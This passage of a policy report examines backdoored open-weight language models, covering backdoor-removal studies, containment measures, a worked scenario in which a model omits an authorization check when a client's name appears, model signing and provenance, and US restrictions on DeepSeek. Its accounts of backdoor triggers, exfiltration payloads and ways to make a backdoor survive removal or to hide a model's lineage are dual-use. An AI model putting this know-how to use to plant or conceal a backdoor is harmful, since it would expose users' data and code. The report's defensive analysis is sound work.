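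$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here h_ℓ(x) is the activity at layer ℓ for prompt x, g(x, t) is the same prompt with trigger t applied, and D is a set of prompts. The team compared the direction of this change in activity for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. All the triggers had the same payload, compliance with harmful requests. Two triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted words, scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. An inserted word paired with a writing style scored 0.6 to 0.8.

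In the removal method, the user first plants a decoy backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up word, "BadMagic", and are paired with compliant answers. The training data also includes some refusals to preserve the model's normal safeguards. The user then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests with the same word, now paired with refusals. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

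The researchers tested the method on versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, each with one other backdoor that the method did not target directly. Those backdoors worked on 55 to 93 percent of triggered requests before the treatment and 0 to 7 percent after it. Another model rated the quality of ordinary answers from 0 to 10. Llama's and Qwen's ratings barely changed, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2, a noticeable loss that the paper's summary of the results omits.

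Simpler treatments of the Llama model did much worse. Fine-tuning on refusals alone left the backdoors working 24 to 88 percent of the time. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, as many people do to run a model on a smaller machine, left them working 69 to 88 percent of the time.

For the removal to work, the decoy must have the same kind of payload as the unknown backdoor. In one test, the decoy made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. The unknown backdoor's success rate fell only from 80 to 62 percent in Llama and from 83 to 48 percent in Qwen, and it did not fall in Mistral. The decoy almost disappeared in all three models, so a user who checked only the decoy would have thought the removal had worked, while the real backdoor still worked about half the time or more.

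Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar pattern with more varied payloads. They studied six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors that switched the language, changed the mood of the text, forced capital or small letters, or produced a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which its trigger had no effect, then tested the others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the switch to German or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the switch to French. General benchmark scores held up. Training on clean text alone left every backdoor in place.

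The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception and kept working nearly every time, whichever of the other kinds the team removed. To explain this, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes each removal made inside the model. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed the model in much the same way as removing the other directly would have.

Bouger and colleagues' test on the Gaperon models comes closest to a user's situation, because Gaperon's developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pre-training, before the team added its own. Removing one of the team's backdoors, which forced lowercase output, also weakened the language switches. But every trigger in the study consisted of three rare words, and the team accepts that the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form. The removal might not affect a backdoor that responds to a date or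 a customer's name.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that, it claims, requires no knowledge of the payload. The method trains the suspect model on harmless science questions, then makes it unlearn them by pushing its internal representation of those questions in the opposite direction. In three models, this cut the success rate of planted backdoors from 93–99 percent to about 1 percent, while seven earlier defences left it at 13–60 percent. Perplexity on simple stories, a rough measure of lost ability, rose by 11–25 percent.

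This result is hard to reconcile with the other two. If unlearning science questions can remove any backdoor, it is odd that Iwahana and colleagues needed a decoy with a matching payload. It is also odd that fixed sentences survived in Bouger's models, since the payloads in *BackFlush* included fixed slurs and false headlines. One possible reason is that Rachapudi and colleagues planted their backdoors while fine-tuning on a set of trivia questions, then reused that set during the cleaning. That may have undone the attacker's training more directly than a user could, because a user doesn't know what data the attacker used. The paper also gives different sizes in the text and in the results for two of its three models. Its figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

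### What a determined developer could do

None of these studies used a backdoor as good as one a determined developer could build. The Gaperon triggers came from real developers, but they were harmless and nobody had tried to make them last. Iwahana and colleagues tested models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but in those models they planted the decoy in the same training run as the unknown backdoor, which a user who downloads a finished model can't do. No study tried to remove a payload that writes insecure code or sends files to an attacker, the payloads that matter most for sabotage and espionage.

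A developer could also design a backdoor to withstand removal. Zhan and colleagues showed that a developer can train a backdoor to survive ordinary fine-tuning much better. Iwahana and colleagues argue that preparing for their method would be difficult, because the user plants the decoy after the model's release. But a developer can run the published method on its own model, see whether the backdoor survives, and continue training until it does. Both Iwahana and Bouger acknowledge that an attacker might build a backdoor that changes the model's internals differently from the likely decoys.

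For a small model, the treatment is cheap enough to be a reasonable precaution. It changes the weights, so the user then has to repeat any performance and safety tests. The user still can't test whether the backdoor is gone without knowing its trigger.

### Limiting what the output can do

Containment assumes that the model may be hostile and limits what its output can cause. Security engineers already restrict agents this way to guard against instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes a rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger "any consequential actions". If the model itself may have a backdoor, the restriction has to apply even when everything the agent reads is trustworthy.

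| Measure | Sending data out | Damaging commands | Flaws in generated code | Subtly wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outbound network access | Stops it, except through permitted destinations | No effect inside the network | No effect | No effect |
| Least privilege for tools | Limits it to data the agent can read | Limits them to systems the agent can change | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed, hashed version | Stops a swapped file only | Stops a swapped file only | Stops a swapped file only | Stops a swapped file only |
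| Scanning and review of code | Catches suspicious code before it runs | Catches suspicious code before it runs | Catches common flaws, often misses absent checks | No effect |
| Second model from another supplier | May flag the command | May flag the command | Catches some | Catches some, where the models disagree |

Blocking network access is the strongest single measure against data theft. The backdoor in Zhan's experiment sent a file of credentials to the attacker's server, and that command fails on a machine without internet access. But few useful agents can work in complete isolation. A coding agent usually needs to download software packages and save its work to a shared repository, and each permitted destination is a possible route for stolen data. If the repository is public, for example, the agent could write a password into a file there without contacting any suspicious address.

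Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that can read only one project folder can't leak payroll records stored elsewhere. But an agent can still misuse the permissions it has. One that handles refunds, for example, must be able to issue them, so it also needs a spending limit or a person's approval.

Microsoft documents a tool called FIDES that enforces limits of this kind outside the model. In its example, an agent reads a public bug report and could then post the project's secret settings as a public comment. FIDES labels the report as untrusted when the agent reads it, and blocks all comments while untrusted or private material is still in use. The agent can still summarise and classify the report. The label for private material is more useful against a backdoor, because it stops the secrets from being published even when the trigger is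 in the company's own files and the agent has read nothing untrusted.

The program that runs the model also needs isolation. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* points out that developers write such programs in memory-unsafe languages, where a bug can let an attacker use specially crafted data to take control of the program.

Using one fixed version of a model and checking its hash protects an organisation against an attacker who swaps the file after testing, but it leaves in place any backdoor in the developer's original.

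A second model from another supplier can check the first one's work, and a trigger planted in one model would probably not set off the other. However, it is hard to confirm that the two are independent. A model trained to imitate another can pick up its faults, as DeepSeek's Llama-based model apparently did from R1, and an American product such as Composer 2 may have a Chinese base model. Two models can also make the same mistake without any backdoor, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

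Bad advice is the hardest payload to contain because the output reaches a person directly. If a model omits an unfavourable clause from a contract summary, it does so without running a tool or sending out data. A second model's summary might include the clause. A lawyer who read the contract would notice the omission, but the summary would then have saved little time. The practical protection is to use an untrusted model only where somebody can check an answer with less work than it takes to produce one.

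### Airbnb and DoorDash

The House committees' investigation partly shows how companies handle this. It began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), and the committees later questioned DoorDash. They drew on company documents, written responses and internal evaluation records, so the public descriptions of safeguards come from the companies.

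According to the report, as quoted by Uren, DoorDash treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted", checks files by hash, allows only secure file formats and relies on overlapping guardrails. Because it checks model files, DoorDash apparently runs at least some of the models itself. Smalley lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb uses its models for customer support and Anysphere for coding, so DoorDash probably uses its models for inventory.

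The hash and format checks would not affect a backdoor in the original model. Distrusting the model's outputs and proposed actions would help, provided that software enforces it. A wrong stock count would be a nuisance, but someone could check it against the shelves. The phrase "overlapping guardrails" is too vague for an outsider to judge the guardrails themselves.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in a customer-service chatbot, along with other open models, some of them American. It told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison. In May 2026 its chief executive told Bloomberg, in a report carried by ArcaMax, that Airbnb is not an Alibaba customer and gives no data to Chinese companies. That rules out Alibaba's online service and is consistent with Airbnb either running Qwen itself or using an outside host.

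He added that an open-source model "does not have access to data". Alibaba does not have access to the data, but the claim is misleading about the model, which has to process a guest's messages, and perhaps booking details, to answer. Uren thinks the companies appear to be taking hidden security problems into account, but he describes only DoorDash's safeguards.

A public chatbot is also an unusually easy target, because anyone who knows a trigger can type it in. The harm depends on the chatbot's permissions. If it can only answer questions, the attacker gets a strange reply in their own chat window. If it can look up any guest's record or approve a refund, the attacker could profit. The most useful protection is to limit each conversation to the records of the guest who has logged in, and to enforce that limit in the booking system, where the model's output can't change it.

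### A coding assistant that responds to one company's name

Suppose a software firm self-hosts a model that has a backdoor, and wins a contract to build a website for a utility company, the invented Northfield Water. The backdoor's trigger is the company's name. When the name appears, the model leaves out one check from the code it writes for customer accounts. The program confirms that a visitor has logged in but not that the bill they request is their own, so any customer can read other people's bills by changing a number in the web address.

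The hash check passes because the file is the developer's original. The secure format doesn't help. Blocking the network doesn't help either, because the flaw goes out in the product the firm ships. Least privilege stops the assistant from publishing code without a person's involvement but doesn't improve the code that person receives.

Testing before use offers a better chance, because the firm can try its own customers' names as triggers. It can give the model the same tasks with and without "Northfield Water" and count the flaws. If the name raises the rate of flawed code from 19 to 90 percent, 20 answers of each kind would make the difference obvious, with about four flawed answers without the name and 18 with it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise as small as the one CrowdStrike measured in R1, the firm would need roughly 400 answers of each kind. The test would miss the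 backdoor if the tasks never involve customer accounts, or if the trigger also needs a second condition that the firm doesn't think of.

The firm could also replace the name with a placeholder in every request and restore it afterwards. This would take little work and would stop a backdoor that activates only on that exact name. But the name also appears in file names, web addresses and old code, and one missed copy is enough to activate the backdoor. A backdoor with a looser trigger might also respond to the town's name or to the wording of the utility's documents.

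An automatic scanner will probably miss the flaw in the model's code. Scanners are good at finding dangerous patterns, such as a password written into a program, but this flaw is a missing check, and the scanner has no information about who should see which bill. A programmer may notice, particularly if the firm's review list includes that question. A second model has a fair chance of finding the flaw if someone asks it who can open each page. The most reliable safeguard is a test that logs in as one customer, requests another's bill and confirms that the request is refused. Someone other than the suspect model should write that test, because a backdoored model could leave out the test along with the check.

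The combined effect of these checks depends on how often the backdoor acts. Suppose, for illustration, that the programmer catches half of these flaws, the second model half and the test 80 percent, and that their misses are independent. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 percent, get through. If the model plants 40 such flaws in the project, the chance that at least one survives is about 87 percent, and the attacker needs only one. But the firm would also have caught about 38 similar flaws in one customer's project, which would look very odd to anyone who sorted the findings by customer. A single flaw would leave no such pattern, but it would have only a 5 percent chance of reaching the finished website. In practice the misses would not be independent, since code that looks natural to a programmer is likely to look natural to a second model too, so the true chance would be higher.

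If code with a missing security check goes into use, an attacker may already know where to find the flaw. Monitoring the live website can still expose an attack, for instance if one login requests thousands of bills. If the firm later learns about the backdoor, it can switch to another model, but the code it has already delivered will still have the flaw. To find that code, the firm needs a record of which model wrote which parts.

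## What can provenance records prove about a model?

A provenance record can prove that a model file is the one its developer released, unchanged, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. The proof that the file is unchanged usually stops applying as soon as someone adapts the model.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

The simplest record is a file's hash. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But the file and its hash come from the same web page, so an attacker who took over the developer's account could replace both.

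A digital signature closes that gap. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\, H(M)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\, H(M),\, \sigma\big) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

Here M is the model file, H(M) is its hash and σ is the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. An attacker who controls the web page but not the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

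The user still has to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, handles this by tying each signature to an account, such as a company email address, that a login provider has confirmed. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, a user checking a model enters the identity they expect, and the check fails if someone else signed it. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, so a developer can notice if a stranger signs something in its name.

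The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adapted this to AI. Its tool, announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), signs models of any format and size. The signature covers all the files that make up a model, so changing the chat template would invalidate it, just as changing the weights would. According to OpenSSF, the tool also accepts self-signed certificates, which signers issue to themselves. Anyone can make one in Alibaba's name, so it is useful only if the user can confirm it with Alibaba by another route.

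A signed build statement also lists what went into a file. Google (2023) proposed using such statements for models, based on SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for ordinary software. Under SLSA, the system that builds a program signs a statement containing the hashes of the inputs, a description of the process and the hash of the result. For a model, the inputs would be the training data, the code and any base model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims for tamper-proof records. The statement is only as trustworthy as the system that signs it, and a developer that trains on its own servers controls that system.

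Two other documents record a model's origin. A model card is the uploader's description of the model, which on Hugging Face can include a field for the base model. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and programs inside a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. A useful entry would give a model's name, version, supplier, licence, hash, base model and training data. Both documents contain whatever their writers chose to include. A signature shows who made the claims, and a law requiring such lists would make false entries riskier without making them easier to detect.

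A signature protects against tampering by others, but not against a developer who planted a backdoor. If Alibaba trained a backdoor into a Qwen model and signed the weights, every signature check would pass.

Signatures still limit a dishonest developer. If it publishes a model file's hash, a customer who is sent a different file can detect the mismatch, and any test of the original applies to every copy with the same hash. If a researcher later finds a backdoor in a signed file, the developer can't claim that an outsider altered it after signing.

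### From the developer to the customer

If a Chinese developer signs a model release, anyone who downloads the model can confirm that it came from that developer, even if they got it from another site. The weak point is adoption. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead OpenSSF's model-signing project, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue is adopting the signing standard. When OpenSSF thanked contributors to the signing work, it named eight companies, all American.

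The software company then fine-tunes the model on invoices. This changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The company can sign the new file and add a statement with the hash of the base model, but from here on the record depends on the company's word. Nobody can confirm the statement from the hashes alone, because two files that differ in one weight have hashes as different as those of two unrelated files.

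Next, a contractor compresses the model to run on cheaper machines, which changes the stored numbers again. This step is easier to check, because compression is a short computation that normally gives the same result with the same software and settings. Someone with the uncompressed file can repeat it and compare hashes. But an audit of the uncompressed model may not hold for the compressed one. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user compresses it.

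Renaming a model file doesn't change its hash, so a company that renames an unmodified model is easy to catch. If the company fine-tunes the model first, the hash no longer matches the original's. Customers who buy the product as an online service never receive a file to check. They have only the contract and, if the company provides one, its bill of materials. If researchers found a backdoor in the base model, a customer without a record of the product's origin wouldn't know it was affected. The House Homeland Security Committee report warns that replacing models derived from a compromised base model can take months.

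### How the origin of Composer 2 became public

Anysphere released Composer 2, the model behind its coding tool Cursor, on 19 March 2026. Its announcement mentioned "continued pre-training of a base model" but didn't name that model, according to a letter sent to the company in April by the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). An outside developer identified the base model within hours.

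According to VentureBeat, the developer, who posts as Fynn, routed Cursor's requests through a small program that could read them. One request contained the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and to reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. According to cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a post on a personal site, Moonshot's head of pre-training matched Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to Kimi's. The accounts are compatible if Fynn found the name and Moonshot's staff then confirmed it.

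Cursor admitted the connection within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the model through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

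Kimi K2.5's licence lets anyone use the model, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor's interface displayed only "Composer 2". VentureBeat thought Cursor might have breached this term, and it is unclear from the public statements whether the arrangement with Fireworks changed that term.

Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained the choice. Cursor had compared candidates on how well they predicted its own code, knew programming and tracked changing values, and on how efficiently they ran. None of these is a security test. The April letter asked Anysphere for every backdoor check it had made on a Chinese model, or its reasons for making none, and for its internal discussions about whether to disclose the model's origin.

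Cursor has since been more open, stating on its product page that Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and that 85 percent of the computing power went into Cursor's own additional training. Such a figure does not show how much of the original model remains. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, reinforcement learning left a planted backdoor almost unchanged.

In November, Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint. Cursor belonged to SpaceX by then, and it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the tool was renamed Grok Build on 30 November.

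The discovery depended on a label that Cursor's staff had typed. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, and if they had, the intercepted request would not have shown the link to Kimi. Customers could have learned about Kimi on the first day from a signed bill of materials, but only if Cursor had written it honestly. Cursor would also have to update it constantly, because the company keeps training Composer on real users' reactions and releases improved versions several times a day.

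### Inferring a model's ancestry

When nobody discloses a model's origin, an investigator can compare the model with its suspected parent. This is easiest when both sets of weights are available, because comparing them number by number is often enough to show whether one model was derived from the other. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained independently have largely unrelated weights even if they share a design, while a fine-tuned copy stays close to its original.

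Someone hiding the connection can defeat that comparison by reordering the units inside each layer, which doesn't change the model's answers. Investigators can instead compare summary statistics that reordering doesn't affect, but these are harder to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and claimed that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. A high correlation might also come from similar designs and training methods, and outsiders couldn't rule that out without Huawei's training records.

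The Composer case is harder, because outsiders could only send prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for this situation. It sends many varied prompts to the suspect model g and the possible parent f and measures how often their outputs agree:

$$A(f,g) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = g(x_i)\big]$$

T is the number of prompts, x_i is one of them, and the bracket is 1 when the two models give the same output and 0 otherwise. No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because unrelated competent models often agree and heavy fine-tuning reduces agreement with the parent. The method therefore also measures agreement between g and a set of unrelated control models. g counts as a descendant of f only if A(f, g) is significantly higher than g's agreement with every control.

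For example, suppose the suspect model's outputs match the possible parent's on 48 percent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 41 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons, which is strong evidence. With 100 prompts, it would arise by chance about one time in six.

The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. It found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it identified as derived actually were. Those are good results for a method that needs no access to the weights, but up to one in ten identifications was wrong, so the test alone is not enough to support a legal case. Kimi K2.5, with about 1.04 trillion parameters, is some 260 times larger than the largest model tested.

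The choice of controls can also skew the result. If one control is another derivative of the same parent, it will agree with the suspect nearly as often as the parent does, and the method will miss the connection. If all the controls come from a very different family, such as older models trained mostly on English, a suspect could resemble the supposed parent only because both are recent and trained on similar text. The test also can't easily distinguish a parent from a sibling.

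A model can also inherit behaviour from another model without inheriting its weights. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal this, and neither would a bill of materials unless it listed the models that generated the training data. This matters for security because such data can pass on faults, as the data from DeepSeek's R1 apparently did.

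### Evidence about the training itself

Ancestry tests show which model a product came from. If the suspect is the original developer, outsiders need evidence about how it trained the model.

The simplest evidence is the training data and code. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2 models with their training datasets and reinforcement-learning recipes. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. None of the four Chinese model families in the 2025 Stanford comparison had published its data. Publishing this material takes little computing power, but it exposes the developer to copyright claims and shows competitors how it trained the model.

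Published data lets outsiders search for poisoned documents, though 250 of them are easy to miss among billions. More importantly, a developer who planted a backdoor would leave the poisoned documents out of the published set. Someone has to repeat the training to confirm that the published data produced the weights.

Repeating the training of a model like DeepSeek's would be expensive but within reach of a government. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, the model beneath R1, at about 2.8 million GPU hours, or $5.6 million. That excludes earlier experiments, which a second team wouldn't have to repeat. The obstacle is the missing training data. Even with the data, two honest runs would end with different weights, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently. A close match wouldn't rule out a backdoor, since an attacker can plant one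 with a small edit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, at Stanford, showed in 2024 how to reproduce training exactly on different types of Nvidia processor, but their largest language model had 117 million parameters, and R1 has more than 5,000 times as many.

Spot checks would cost less. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and an auditor repeats some of the segments in between. If the auditor repeats a random share r of the segments and the developer tampered with k of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

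$$P \approx 1 - (1-r)^{k}$$

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, 10 of which include poisoned data that the developer left out of its records. An auditor who repeats 5 percent of the segments would have about a 40 percent chance of catching the tampering, and the work would cost about $280,000 based on DeepSeek's figures. Repeating 26 percent would raise the chance to 95 percent. An auditor should always repeat the final segments, since a developer would probably add a backdoor late, after safety training. Checking a training run by repeating parts of it is called proof of learning. The method dates from 2021, and researchers later found ways to forge the records it relies on.

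Cryptography could remove the need to repeat any of the training. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer publishes a short mathematical proof that the weights came from a particular dataset and procedure, without revealing either. Checking the proof takes less than a second, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. Kaizen, a system that cryptographers published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step for R1 would take nearly two years, and training takes many thousands of steps.

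Hardware could provide provenance records more cheaply. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips have a confidential mode that blocks the server's owner from accessing the chip's memory. In this mode, with a suitable main processor, the chip also signs a statement about the software it is running. A developer could use this to produce a signed record of the data and code that went into a training run, but everyone relying on the record would have to trust the chipmaker. An American agency might accept Nvidia's signature for a Chinese model, but probably not Huawei's if the model had been trained on Huawei chips.

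| Evidence | Cost | Present scale | Which leading developers offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published data and code | Little computing power; legal and commercial exposure | Complete models, including Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia; none of the four Chinese families that Stanford compared |
| Independent retraining | About $5.6 million for a model like DeepSeek-V3 | Exact repetition at 117 million parameters | None known |
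| Spot checks of training segments | A fraction of the cost of retraining | Research experiments | None known |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Far beyond the cost of the training itself | About 10 million parameters | None known |
| Signed record from the hardware | Probably modest | No public example for a leading model | None known |

Even a perfect proof of training would show only that certain data and code produced the weights. Someone would still have to examine the data for poison. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed a way to hide a backdoor in them. An auditor could prevent that by having the developer draw the numbers from a public source that neither side controls.

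## What have governments restricted so far, and why is a general ban hard to write?

Governments have mostly restricted what their own employees and contractors may use, and most of the rules concern DeepSeek's app and online service. The broadest American measure, an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public in October 2026, also covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's technology, but it does not apply to private users. A general ban would have to define what counts as a Chinese model, survive a free-speech challenge and deal with files that people have already copied. Its supporters have an answer to each problem, but some work only for a narrower ban.

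### The DHS order against DeepSeek

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 applies to civilian federal agencies. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on the recommendation of the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that assesses the risks of technology the government buys. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS can issue such orders for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. A company can challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington. The act gives none of these officials power over what private companies use in their own business.

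The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 20 October 2026, months after the order took effect. The best-supported date for Mullin's signing of the order is 24 July, which appears in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's alert on The Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) gives 26 July.

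The order requires agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. It also requires them to remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The procurement instruction doesn't mention third-party products, so on a literal reading an agency could buy an American product that runs on a DeepSeek model and then have to remove it.

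An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, it can't carry out a critical function without the product. It must name the product, justify the request and propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on requests. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), requests are due within 60 days of the order's issuance. Counting from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. CyberScoop describes the rule differently, as 60 days' advance notice. The Secretary must review the order every year.

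Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must also make a "reasonable inquiry", according to Wiley's alert, into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products, or products made with them, or used them in performing the contract. They must report any they find within three business days. Federal procurement rules define a reasonable inquiry as a search of the information a company already has, with no need for an audit. A contractor that never recorded which model its supplier used could therefore search honestly and find nothing.

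The military and intelligence agencies have separate orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that neither order includes reasons, and that the civilian order is broader because it covers products developed with DeepSeek implementations.

### Which of the grounds apply to downloaded weights

DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". Most of the dangers it listed arise only when someone uses DeepSeek's own app or servers.

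| Ground | What it concerns | Does it apply to a self-hosted copy? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has wide legal access to them | Online service | No |
| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal data and may let it track users' devices | Online service | No |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Online service and app | No |
| Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iOS app | App | No |
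| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Weights and the files around them | Yes |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Weights | Yes |

DHS limited the second ground to "DeepSeek-hosted instances", according to the text quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Only the fifth ground would justify removing a copy from an agency's own server, and DHS gave weak evidence for it. In the passage quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, DHS wrote that the "models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cited flaws in the iOS app as support. Those flaws are not evidence about the weights, which an agency can run without installing the app.

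DHS had better evidence available. CAISI's finding that outsiders could easily hijack DeepSeek agents and CrowdStrike's finding about insecure code both came from tests of the published weights. The sixth ground, which MeriTalk reports, is closer to those findings, but it describes a fault that every language model has to some degree.

The order can be reasonable even though the evidence is weak. A government can refuse to buy a product on a suspicion that would not justify banning it for everyone, because it loses little by refusing and has other suppliers. The 2018 act is about risk and doesn't require proof that a supplier has done harm.

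### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers

The wording has at least four possible meanings, and the security case for removal differs among them.

1. **The product sends requests to DeepSeek's service.** All the data grounds apply, and an agency may be able to spot the connection in its network traffic.
2. **The product runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers.** The data stays in the United States. The remaining risks are a backdoor, weak safeguards and slanted output, and the agency has to ask the supplier which model is inside.
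3. **The product contains a derivative, or a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs.** DeepSeek's small Llama-based models belong here. The weights no longer match any published DeepSeek file, or never did.
4. **A programmer used a DeepSeek model to write some of the code.** The finished product contains no model at all. The only risk is a flaw in the code, and nothing in the code reliably reveals which model wrote it.

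CNews' *Власти США запретили сами себе ПО, созданное с помощью DeepSeek* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by The Register, notes that the order does not specify whether the phrase means the first or the fourth. It also points out that users of gateways such as OpenRouter may not know which model answered a request.

According to Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), a Turkish report, the order does not separately mention agencies that run the published weights themselves. The Register and Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, think the order's general wording covers models hosted in the United States. Moussouris considers that excessive because American hosting removes most of the data risk, but she supports keeping DeepSeek's app and servers away from government systems.

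The fourth reading would be almost impossible to enforce. Ordinary government software includes thousands of open-source components written by volunteers, and a contractor could not certify that none of those volunteers had asked a DeepSeek model for help. The second reading fits the words better, since a product that runs DeepSeek's weights uses an implementation of DeepSeek, and a supplier can say whether its product runs them. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that governments will have to make such requirements clear and technically enforceable.

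The order is also narrow because, as CyberScoop points out, DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names. An agency could replace a DeepSeek model with Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi and still comply, although Chinese intelligence law applies equally to all three companies.

### Device bans and the defence act

US agencies began restricting DeepSeek within days of its rise to fame. The Pentagon's IT agency started blocking access to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy and NASA also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. In March the Commerce Department told staff not to download or open any app or website tied to DeepSeek, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reported. Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee also limited its use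 by state employees.

Congress considered a general rule for federal devices at the same time. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). CNews reported that the bill made no progress.

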